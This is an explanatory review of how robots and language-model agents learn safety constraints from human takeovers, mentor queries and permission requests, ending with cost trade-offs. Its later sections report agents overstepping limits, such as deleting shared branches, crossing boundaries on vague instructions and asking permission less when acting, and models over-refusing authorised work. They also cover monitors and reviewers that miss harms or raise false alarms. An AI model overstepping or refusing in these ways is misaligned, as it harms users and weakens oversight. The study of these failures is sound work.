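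This evidence is indirect because the first study's main results don't divide the takeovers by cause. A robot that recovers sooner may also learn sooner and get into fewer dangerous positions, so some of the takeovers it avoided could have been for safety. The tasks also used a single arm at a workspace, handling objects such as tubes and towels. In a house with a staircase, safety might account for more of the takeovers.

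The claim also depends on whether we count damage as well as the operator's time. The intervention rate gives ten seconds spent freeing a stuck towel the same weight as ten seconds spent preventing a collision. If the operator failed to prevent one serious collision, the damage could outweigh all the time she had saved on towels.

The rate also doesn't measure how long someone has to pay attention. Training on the ring task took about 131 minutes, and people controlled 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But those 24 seconds were spread over training, and the method relied on a person for safety overrides, so someone had to be ready to step in. The studies support the claim for hands-on time in these tasks, but not for harm or attention.

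A progress gate also can't replace a person who knows the constraints. If the household robot takes the shortest route to the switch, across the carpet, it makes excellent progress, so the gate won't trigger.

### When corrections disagree

The robot could copy the action a person takes during a takeover, but people don't correct a robot in exactly the same way each time. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that people's corrections to a seven-joint robot arm varied about three times as much at one joint as at another. Its method therefore follows people closely where they are consistent and gives the robot more freedom elsewhere.

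BEE starts from a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A second network predicts how a person would correct each proposed movement. For each part i of the movement, it gives the expected corrected value âᵢ and the spread σᵢ. The robot's policy then maximises reward while trying to satisfy

(1/D) Σᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ ε

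where aᵢ is the value the policy chooses, D is the number of parts and ε is a fixed limit. If corrections vary three times as much at one joint as at another, the same deviation counts one ninth as much there.

The table compares BEE with RLT, a method that uses the corrections without this distinction. An operator took over when the robot was about to fail in a way it could not recover from.

| Task | Success before this training | Success: RLT | Success: BEE | Human control: RLT | Human control: BEE |
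|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% | 26.2% | 27.4% |

BEE had the highest success rate in every task, but people still controlled almost two thirds of the steps in the cloth task. The results for the charger and cloth tasks cover only the final, precise part of each task. With about three times as much training data, RLT also reached a 97% success rate on the charger task.

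The formula that Zhao and colleagues call a constraint limits how far the robot departs from the predicted correction, not how much harm it does. Variation between corrections also doesn't always mean that the choice is unimportant. Suppose the robot is heading for a lamp, and its owner steers it left half the time and right the other half. If nothing in the robot's data shows which side she will choose, the average correction is straight ahead, into the lamp. The large spread lets the robot move sideways, but it doesn't show that the robot must not go straight ahead.

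People are also inconsistent about when they step in. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would have taken over. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by more than a third of a second. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. In 3.3 seconds, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels about 1.7 metres.

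A person's reaction time matters for methods that learn from the moment of takeover. GAINS subtracts 1 from the reward just before a person steps in, so if the person reacts late, the penalty falls on the wrong action. To allow for this, GAINS estimates a range of possible total rewards for each action instead of only the average, and chooses the action with the best results in the lower part of that range.

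For example, suppose action A always leads to a total of 6, while action B leads to 10 in 70% of runs and to −1 in the other 30%. B has the higher average, at 6.7. But the worst half of B's results average 3.4, compared with 6 for A, so GAINS chooses A.

In a simulated task of pushing boxes to their targets, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, and its final policy caused no safety violations. Without the cautious choice of actions, its success rate was 13.4% lower and it averaged 28 more violations during training. On two real robots, one picking up a spoon and the other inserting a USB plug, its success rate over the latest ten training runs passed 90% within 35 to 60 minutes. None of the experiments used perfectly consistent takeover timing, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from handling late or early takeovers.

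GAINS also penalizes takeovers but doesn't limit their number. Success is worth 10 points, so ignoring discounting, a robot that causes nine takeovers before succeeding still earns a positive total reward.

### What a takeover leaves unclear

An intervention meant something different in each experiment. In the Atari games, the researchers intended to block only catastrophes, so a block meant that the action was forbidden. In BEE, an intervention meant that the robot was about to fail. In HIL-SERL, it could also mean that the robot was wasting time.

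Suppose a home robot hesitates at the edge of a carpet, and its owner grabs the controls and steers it around the carpet. She may only have been impatient, in which case the robot will take needless detours if it concludes that the carpet is forbidden. Or she may have been protecting the carpet, and a robot that concludes it was too slow may learn to cross the carpet faster.

The action a person substitutes when she takes over helps the agent only a little, because it is as ambiguous as any other demonstration. An agent that learns only to avoid takeovers may also get worse at its task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues saw this with RLIF, an earlier method that learns from interventions. The original version, which has no reward for success, soon got worse at a simulated cabinet-opening task.

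A lack of objection is weak evidence here too. Peng and colleagues treat every action the person doesn't interrupt as acceptable, but she may have missed some violations. Such mistakes can matter a lot. In the Road Runner experiment, correcting the labels for 20 minutes prevented most of the deaths.

One remedy would be to record the reason for each takeover, for example with separate buttons for "unsafe" and "too slow". Saunders and colleagues suggest having the person explain what makes an action catastrophic, which would take more effort per takeover but might let the Blocker learn from fewer examples. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' driving experiment, asking about safety separately took hardly any extra time.

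Even a clear reason for a takeover doesn't show whether it was necessary. If the owner stops the robot just before it reaches the carpet, neither the owner nor the robot learns whether it would have turned in time.

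## How often must an agent ask when mistakes cannot be undone?

In the Road Runner experiment, the Blocker still let through about one death per 10,000 frames. The game restarts after each death, so these deaths did little harm. If the first death had been final, an agent with this death rate would have had about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 frames.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how rarely an agent can ask a mentor for help and still be almost as safe as the mentor when some errors are irreparable. They call any irreparable error a catastrophe, whether it is a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. Before it acts, the agent can ask the mentor, who shows what she would do in the same situation.

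### Why a low average loss is not enough

In online learning, an agent has to perform well while it learns. The usual guarantee is that its average loss per step goes to zero as the number of steps T grows. An agent can meet this standard and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose its risk at each step is 1/√T, which is 1% over 10,000 steps and 0.1% over a million. The average risk falls towards zero as T grows, but the total risk is √T, or 100 and 1,000 respectively, and the chance of avoiding every catastrophe is almost zero in both cases.

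The usual guarantees also assume that the agent can try every option, either because actions have no lasting effect, because the agent can always return to where it was, or because the environment resets after each episode, as it does for SABRE. Without such an assumption, an agent that learns only by trying cannot tell whether an untried action is harmless or fatal.

Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply instead of averaging. Let pₜ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at step t if the agent takes action a in situation s, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is then

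p₁(s₁, a₁) × p₂(s₂, a₂) × … × p_T(s_T, a_T)

An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. For a 99% chance, it would have to be about 99.999% safe at each step.

Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. If the mentor has a 99.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 98% chance, the regret is 1.5 percentage points. Both the regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks must go to zero as T grows. The agent never observes p. After an uneventful step, it knows only that no catastrophe occurred, which is also the most likely result of an action with a 1% risk.

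### How far an answer carries

A robot hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues make this possible with an assumption they call local generalisation. They describe each situation as a list of n numbers. If m(s) is the action the mentor would take in s, then for any two situations s and s′ and at every step

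| p(s, m(s)) − p(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

If the agent is in s but does what the mentor would do in s′, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between s and s′. L is a fixed number that the agent doesn't need to know.

The cleaning robot near the stairs moves forward 10 cm at a time, and its situation is a single number, its distance from the stairs. The owner would drive forward from 40 cm or more and stop below that. The robot falls if it drives forward from less than 10 cm. Just below 10 cm, driving forward lowers the chance of avoiding a fall from 1 to 0, and the nearest situation in which the owner would drive is 30 cm away, so the assumption holds with L = 1/30, or about 0.033 per centimetre. If the owner were willing to drive from 10.1 cm, that situation would be only 0.1 cm from one in which driving causes a fall, and L would have to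 be 10. The assumption is much easier to satisfy when the mentor keeps well away from danger.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to match the mentor every time. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks only rarely cannot do this in general, even if the mentor's rule is simple.

### When the questions can never become rare

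Local generalisation alone is not enough either. For any method in which the share of steps where the agent asks a question falls to zero, Plaut and colleagues construct cases in which the mentor never causes a catastrophe but the agent becomes nearly certain to cause one as T grows.

In their construction, the agent sees a random number between 0 and 1 at each step and chooses between two actions. They divide the range into f equal sections and toss a coin for each section to decide which action is safe there. The other action's risk rises from zero at the section's edges to L/(2f) in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. Because each section has its own coin toss, an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others, and the agent can only guess in any section where it has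 never asked.

Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 10,000 questions in 100 million steps. With a million sections, at least 99% never get a question. The agent guesses wrong about half the time in those sections, so it takes about 50 million wrong actions. Each has an average risk of only one in four million, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about four in a million.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask once in each and learn every safe action. With as many sections as steps, each risk would be so small that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the share of steps with a question falls to zero, a suitable number of sections always exists. Knowing L and the whole sequence of situations in advance doesn't help the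 agent.

### Acting alone near earlier answers

An owner's rule usually has a pattern to learn, unlike a million coin tosses. The positive result requires the mentor's rule to belong to a class that the agent knows and that an ordinary online learner could learn if catastrophes were impossible.

Two standard measures define which classes qualify. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations to which the rules in the class can assign every combination of two actions. For rules of the form "drive if the distance is at least t cm", it is 1, because no such rule assigns "drive" to 30 cm and "stop" to 50 cm. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses each situation can force the best possible learner to make. For the same rules, it is infinite if distances can be arbitrarily precise, because the opponent can always choose a distance between the largest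 one known to mean "stop" and the smallest one known to mean "drive".

The theorem applies if the Littlestone dimension is finite. It also applies if only the VC dimension is finite, provided no set of situations is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.

The algorithm gives each candidate rule a weight and works as follows:

1. With a small probability, the agent asks the mentor at random and lowers the weight of every rule that predicted the wrong action.
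2. Otherwise, it picks a rule at random, favouring those with more weight, and considers the action that rule recommends.
3. It looks for the nearest situation on record in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If that situation is farther away than a set distance r, the agent asks, follows the mentor and records her answer. If not, it acts alone.

For the robot near the stairs, suppose r is 3 cm and the records so far are "drive" at 60 cm and 50 cm, and "stop" at 35 cm. The table shows five later moments and leaves out the random questions.

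| Distance to stairs | Recommended action | Nearest record of that action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 cm | Drive | 50 cm | The robot drives |
| 45 cm | Drive | 50 cm | It asks, and the owner drives |
| 43 cm | Drive | 45 cm | It drives |
| 42 cm | Stop | 35 cm | It asks, and the owner drives |
| 39 cm | Drive | 42 cm | It drives, although the owner would have stopped |

The last move is a harmless mistake because the robot ends up 29 cm from the stairs. As long as r is below 30 cm, the robot cannot drive off the edge by itself.

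The robot must compare only situations with the same action. At 37 cm, the nearest "drive" record is at 42 cm, so the robot asks before driving. A general novelty test would classify the situation as familiar because there is a closer record at 35 cm, but the owner stopped there, so that record is no evidence that driving is safe.

Learning from the random questions limits the number of mistakes, while the distance test limits the cost of each one to L × r. The total extra risk is therefore at most

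number of mistakes × L × r

A smaller r makes each mistake less dangerous but leads to more questions. Leaving out constants, Plaut and colleagues choose r and the rate of random questions so that the bounds are

extra risk: (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ)

where d is the dimension of the class of rules and D is the largest distance between two situations the agent meets. With one feature, the first bound falls roughly as T^(−1/3). The number of questions grows roughly as T^(5/6), so the share of steps with a question goes to zero.

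### When one action changes everything that follows

This comparison evaluates the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, even if the agent's own choices led to them. It can therefore miss the harm those choices did, as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows with its "Heaven or Hell" example. One action leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and another leads to Hell, where it is low forever. Once an agent is in Hell, all its actions are equally good, so it makes no further mistakes and some earlier guarantees would count it as a success.

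The 2025 paper instead starts the mentor and the agent in the same state and compares the rewards of their separate runs. The environment never resets, and some states may be impossible to leave. The agent has to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, which it can't do if it ends up in Hell and the mentor doesn't.

The proof consists of three reductions. A reduction turns any method that solves one problem into a method that solves another.

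1. **From constant to occasional answers.** Take an ordinary learning algorithm that expects the right answer after every step. The agent asks at k random steps out of T and trains the algorithm only on those. If the algorithm makes at most 5 mistakes in 1,000 steps with answers, the agent makes at most about 50 in 10,000 steps on average.
2. **From few mistakes to few catastrophes.** The agent follows this algorithm but asks whenever the distance test finds the situation unfamiliar. As before, the extra risk is at most the number of mistakes times L × r.
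3. **From few catastrophes to high reward.** The algorithm stays the same. It never observes p, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and its guarantee covers every definition that satisfies local generalisation. The proof chooses p to represent the chance of moving into particular states. It follows that the agent is almost as likely as the mentor to be in any given group of states.

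If the bound from the second reduction is R, then by the third reduction the agent's total reward over T steps is at most (T + 1) × R less than the mentor's. With 1,000 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and R = 0.01, the agent earns at most about 10 points less than the mentor. R goes to zero as T grows, so the average loss per step does too.

Local generalisation now has to apply to the probabilities of next states. If the agent in s copies the mentor's action from s′, the probability of any group of next states may change by at most L × distance(s, s′). Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of its kind for environments with infinitely many states. Two earlier methods from 2019 that used outside help assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask for help in every one.

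### What the bounds amount to

In the 2025 version, the agent asks fewer questions than in the original, but the extra risk falls more slowly. With one feature, the number of questions grows as T^(3/4) and the bound on extra risk falls roughly as T^(−1/4). The table shows the resulting values for a feature between 0 and 1, with L, d, σ and all hidden constants set to 1.

| Steps planned | Random questions | Questions about unfamiliar situations | Mistakes, at most | Extra risk of catastrophe, at most |
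|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32,000 (3.2% of steps) | 2,400 | 360 | 36% |
| 1 billion | 5.6 million (0.56%) | 66,000 | 2,900 | 9% |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion (0.1%) | 2 million | 22,000 | 2% |

The total risk is lower for longer runs because the agent uses a smaller r from the start. For a million steps, r is a thousandth of the range, and for a trillion steps it is a millionth.

The bounds can be very loose. If the range is one metre, L for the stairs is 3.3 and the first bound on extra risk rises to about 120%, which guarantees nothing, even though r would be 0.1 cm and the robot would never fall.

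The bounds also do not show when the questions or risks occur. At the start the agent has no records, so every situation is unfamiliar and it asks almost constantly. The early period is about as safe as the mentor, but it takes a lot of her time. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with recorded data, so the agent would not have to ask about every part of the space.

How often the agent must ask depends most on the number of features, n. To halve the share of steps on which it asks, the planned run must be about 2^(2n+2) times as long. That is 16 times as long for one feature, 64 times for two, and about 4 million times for ten, and a camera image has far more than ten features.

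### A mentor who is present and safe

Both papers measure the agent against the mentor, so the agent can inherit her risks. A mentor who is 99.99% safe at each step has about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely, and an agent that only matches her has no regret. The 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe over the whole run and suggests that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

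The agent can also inherit its mentor's habits, such as a detour around a carpet that she would let it cross. It finds a safe optimal policy only if she already follows one. One of the 2019 methods, by Kosoy, can do better than its mentor if she takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but it assumes a finite number of possible environments.

The theorems also require the mentor's answers to follow one fixed rule from the known class. The two operators who watched videos of failing robots did not do this, since each marked different takeover times for the same video. The mentor also has to answer before the robot moves, and a question may come at any step of a run that may last for years.

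When nobody is there to answer its questions, an agent may be able to quit the task. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told 12 language models to quit simulated tasks when they could not rule out harm. This raised average safety by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

The distance between situations has to reflect how dangerous it is to confuse them. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good distance measure would have to put the two spots far apart. The agent needs to know exactly how far its current situation is from the relevant earlier ones, though it doesn't need to know how to describe situations in numbers. Plaut and colleagues compare this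 to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

An agent that asks for help when it is unsure may still ask too late. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right. They then moved the coin to random places and let the agent ask for help from a second agent trained on the new levels. Asking helped, but an agent that asked when unsure of its next action usually did so at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

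An anomaly detector did better, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene, but it was still only about as good as asking at random. Further tests suggested that this representation did not include the coin. If so, the detector could not distinguish two scenes that differed only in the coin's position, and no choice of r would make the agent ask.

A larger comparison had similar results. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control to a simulated expert, in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. No method was best in more than three environments. Simple confidence scores clearly beat the anomaly detector in 10 environments, and asking at random beat more elaborate methods in several. A method that trained in the test environment with the expert's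 help often scored far higher, which shows that much better rules for asking exist.

These results don't show that asking at random is safe. Both experiments measured average reward over many separate games, so a failure in one game didn't affect the next. If a run contains ten moments when the agent would otherwise make a fatal mistake, and it asks at random half the time, it has about a one in a thousand chance of asking at all ten.

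## Do written rules and permission requests work for language-model agents?

The agents in the mentor experiments asked another program for help. Agents built on large language models can ask a person, who can also give them rules in ordinary sentences. These agents run commands and call software tools, for example to edit files, send email or buy things. A permission request pauses the agent before an action until the user approves or refuses it.

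### From a sentence to a cost

Suppose a programmer tells an agent "do not change files outside this project". To train the agent on this rule, someone has to turn the sentence into a number. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose a mapping M that takes a sentence and returns a cost function:

c = M("do not change files outside this project")

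The state s is the text so far, including the request and the results of earlier commands. In the paper, an action a is the next piece of text, but for an agent with tools it could be a whole command. The cost c(s, a) would be 1 if the command changes a file outside the project and 0 otherwise. The agent could then train as in any constrained Markov decision process, with a limit on total cost.

This one sentence covers every file on the computer, including files that don't exist yet, and every way of changing them. Zhang and colleagues' robot would need a separate feature for each file. But the sentence still leaves some cases open:

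| Action | Does the rule forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Delete a photo from the user's picture folder | Yes |
| Edit the project's own code | No |
| Install a package the project needs, which adds files to a system folder | Yes, if taken literally, but the programmer may expect it |
| Delete old versions of the project from a shared server | Unclear, because the server copy may or may not count as part of the project |
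| Publish the project on a public website | Probably not, although this could reveal secrets |

M would have to settle all these cases, but Chua and colleagues did not build or test it. In their experiment, they instead learned a cost function from examples of good and bad runs. An agent moved through a 5 × 5 grid described in text ("You are in room (2, 3)") and had to reach a goal without entering a danger zone. As in RLSF, they treated every step of a bad run as unsafe.

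The learned cost reduced violations from 1.76 to 0.83 per run, but the agent reached the goal safely in only about 20% of runs. A version based on DistilBERT, a small language model, had no violations and also reached the goal in 20% of runs. The same model with a hand-written cost succeeded in 90% of runs, with 0.08 violations per run. An agent that never leaves its starting room also has no violations, so zero violations is weak evidence here.

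*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses safe/unsafe labels instead of written rules to learn a set of linear limits on a language model's internal representations. These resemble the limits CoCoRL places on feature totals. Chen, As and Krause tested the method on text answers, not on agents that use tools.

### Checking rules while the agent runs

A system can also check each action against written rules just before the agent takes it, without training the agent on those rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for the company's coding agent. The agent may edit files inside the project without a check, because the programmer can review and undo those edits. A second language model reviews most other actions that could do harm, including changes to files outside the project. It reads the user's messages,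 the agent's commands and written rules about what to block and allow.

The reviewer first makes a quick yes/no decision, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

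In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up old branches" may want old versions of the code deleted only from her own computer, but the agent also deletes them from a shared server.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a broader kind of rule, such as "never delete anything". A language model read each tool's description and decided which rules applied to it. In a simulation, it failed to block 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced missed blocks to 11% but raised wrongful blocks to 7%.

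Agents do much better when a rule leaves nothing to interpret. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave three language models written policies that settled every case. Their accuracy was between 97.3% and 100%, with each type of case weighted equally. The main difficulty seems to be deciding what a rule means in a case its author didn't consider, so the agent has to know when to ask.

### Does the agent ask at the right moment?

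Pochampally also tested ten models on requests without such policies. In one pair of scenarios, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent either moves a file to the trash, where it remains recoverable for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. A good agent should be more willing to move a file to the trash without asking than to delete it permanently.

The models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had not requested the action. Making an action irreversible had a smaller effect, between 17 and 63 points, although some of these scenario pairs also differed in other ways.

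These were judgements about a proposed action. When the models carried out the same tasks with simulated tools, all ten asked for permission less often, and one dropped from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. Some of this drop may be harmless, because a model that chooses its own action can pick one that needs no permission. Even so, testing how a model judges a proposed action may greatly overestimate how often it will ask when it acts.

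*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) seems to show the opposite problem. It gave models a proposed workplace action and the evidence for and against it. The models wrongly held back authorised work 28.1% of the time, but wrongly allowed unsafe work only 1.0% of the time. In one scenario, signed checks confirmed that a debt notice was lawful and correct, but 24 of the 30 model configurations still refused to send it without review. The scenario resembled a known scandal over unlawful debt notices.

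The two results are compatible because a model can be too cautious as a reviewer and still overstep its limits as an agent. Serdar and Mertayak tested only judgement, in cases where the evidence was sufficient to decide. In UnderSpecBench, which they also cite, agents acted on vague instructions and crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

In everyday use, on the most complex tasks, the coding agent paused for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary of Anthropic's research posted by CFA UK, a society for investment professionals. This doesn't show whether the agent paused before the steps that mattered.

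### When approval becomes a habit

Users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would also approve 97% of requests if that share were harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything the agent proposes.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced the command in one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

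Anthropic published these results to justify making automatic review the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. The decline within sessions is still a serious problem for any method that relies on frequent questions.

It also makes each approval less informative. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and approve 97% of harmless ones. An approval then lowers the chance that the command is dangerous only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,120. Zhang and colleagues' robot would treat the same approval as proof that the change was allowed.

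In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported, and evidence from the testers in Anthropic's study suggests that actual attention may be lower.

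Even an attentive user may not understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not which files it will change. It would help to ask about the result instead, as with the supervisor who confused two switches.

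### Setting the rules in advance

Letting users decide in advance can reduce the number of requests. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

| Who decides | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
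|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Users who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. It was unclear whether the rules saved time overall, counting the time spent setting them.

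The second row shows that asking permission at the right time isn't enough. The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, but users approved 46.1% of them. Some of these approvals may reflect what users wanted. Most participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport, for example, and an unrequested action is a violation only if the person objects to it. The study was also a simulation, so participants had no money or privacy to lose.

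### Warning before it is too late

An agent has to ask permission while the user can still prevent the harm. But if it asks too early, there may be nothing wrong yet, and repeated false alarms could teach the user to ignore later requests. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a separate language model to handle this trade-off. Before each action, this model chooses whether the agent should continue, ask or stop.

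The training data mark three moments in each unsafe run: when the risk first becomes visible, when the agent breaks the rule, and the last step at which someone can still prevent the harm. Suppose an agent is clearing old files from a project:

- At step 3, its list of files to delete includes a folder from another project.
- At step 5, it moves that folder to the trash, which breaks the rule about files outside the project.
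- At step 7, it empties the trash. Blocking this step would still save the folder.

During training, StepSafe receives these scores:

| Steps in the example | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: no visible risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3–4: risk visible, rule not yet broken | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 5: about to break the rule | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 6: rule broken, harm still preventable | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
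| 7: last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

For each step, the training method samples several responses and compares each response's score with the average score of the others. A missed danger at step 7 therefore doesn't count against a correct decision to continue at step 1. Safe steps and steps that need intervention receive equal total weight, because the safe ones would otherwise dominate.

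StepSafe also learns from its false alarms. It writes a rule explaining when a suspicious pattern is harmless, such as when an agent has permission to include personal data in a report. The training method keeps the rule only if it clears at least half of the false alarms tested and none of the known violations tested.

Gu and colleagues tested StepSafe on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. A harm counts as missed if the monitor did not intervene by the last useful step.

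| Monitor | Harms missed | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepGuard, an earlier monitor | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| ShieldAgent, an earlier monitor | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, a general model | 22.2% | 11.5% |

ShieldAgent misses few harms because it raises an alarm in most runs, including safe ones. The smaller version of StepSafe improves on StepGuard in both columns, but Claude Sonnet 5 does better still. In 59.1% of unsafe runs, the smaller version first intervened at the last useful step or the step before. It intervened earlier in 19.5%, and too late or never in 21.3%.

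If unsafe runs are rare, false alarms would greatly outnumber real ones. If 10 runs in 1,000 were unsafe, the smaller version would catch about 7 of them and raise false alarms in about 198 safe runs. A person reviewing every alarm would see about 27 false ones for every real one. The test did not measure how carefully people would respond.

StepSafe also judged recordings, so its warnings could not change what the agent did next. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the training labels, which mark when each risk became visible and when it was too late to act. A monitor on a running agent would have to identify both points without knowing what happens next.

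### Assumptions that no longer hold

Zhang and colleagues could look for the fewest useful questions because their robot had a complete list of features and a model of what each action would change. But a software agent can discover new tools while it works, and a script can change files that you couldn't predict from its name. One could still confine the agent to an isolated workspace, which is close to treating every unknown feature as locked. Anthropic describes this as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need access outside the workspace.

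A software agent may also lack a known safe fallback. SABRE's robot can stand still, and a software agent can quit, as in the tests by Bonagiri and colleagues. Quitting works well if the agent hasn't changed anything yet. But if it has deleted an old database before finishing copying the data to a new one, quitting could leave the user with neither. Anthropic's system hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, it ends the process, whatever state the work is in.

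Adaptive Constraint Learning can try unsafe options because any damage stays inside its simulator, but a test environment for software agents may not be fully isolated. An agent that could reach another company's systems during testing, for example, could harm outsiders who never agreed to take part.

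## How much human effort is worth spending to avoid a risky trial?

One way to compare different plans for learning the same constraint is to give each question, trial and violation a price:

total cost = (price of a query × queries) + (price of a trial × trials) + (price of a violation × violations)

Human effort, harm and delay need a common unit, such as minutes of the owner's time. Suppose the household robot could finish its job five minutes sooner by pushing a box aside instead of taking a safe detour. There is a 10% chance that the owner objects, and she would give up an hour to avoid the harm. Answering a question takes her one minute.

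| Choice | Average gain in minutes |
|---|---|
| Take the detour | 0 |
| Push the box without asking | 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.5 |
| Ask, and push only if she agrees | 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 |

In general, let c be the effort a question takes, p the probability of a violation, v the loss from a violation and g the gain from an allowed action. The robot should ask if c is less than both p × v and (1 − p) × g. If the first condition fails, the question takes more effort than removing the risk is worth. If the second fails, permission isn't worth a question, so the robot should take the detour. One answer can also cover many runs, so if the robot does this job 20 times, permission is worth 90 minutes on average instead of 4.5.

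Whoever plans the learning uses these weights to trade human effort against risky trials. They don't allow a trained agent to break a constraint whenever the reward is high enough. If no violation is acceptable, however much human effort it would save, the planner can choose only among plans without violations.

### More trials or more violations

The speed dial shows how the choice of plan depends on the weights given to human effort and risk. When the owner can judge a setting only after a trial, repeated halving finds her limit among the 1,023 settings in ten trials, but all ten could be violations. She needs a different plan if she wants to guarantee fewer.

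This is a version of the egg-dropping puzzle, which asks for the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when only a few eggs are available. A broken egg corresponds to a violation. Let S(n, v) be the number of settings the robot can resolve with n trials and at most v violations. If the first trial is a violation, the robot has n − 1 trials and v − 1 violations left for the settings below. If the owner accepts it, the robot has n − 1 trials and v violations left for the settings above. Therefore

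S(n, v) = S(n − 1, v − 1) + 1 + S(n − 1, v)

*An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem* (2026) gives the solution as a sum of binomial coefficients:

S(n, v) = (n choose 1) + (n choose 2) + … + (n choose v)

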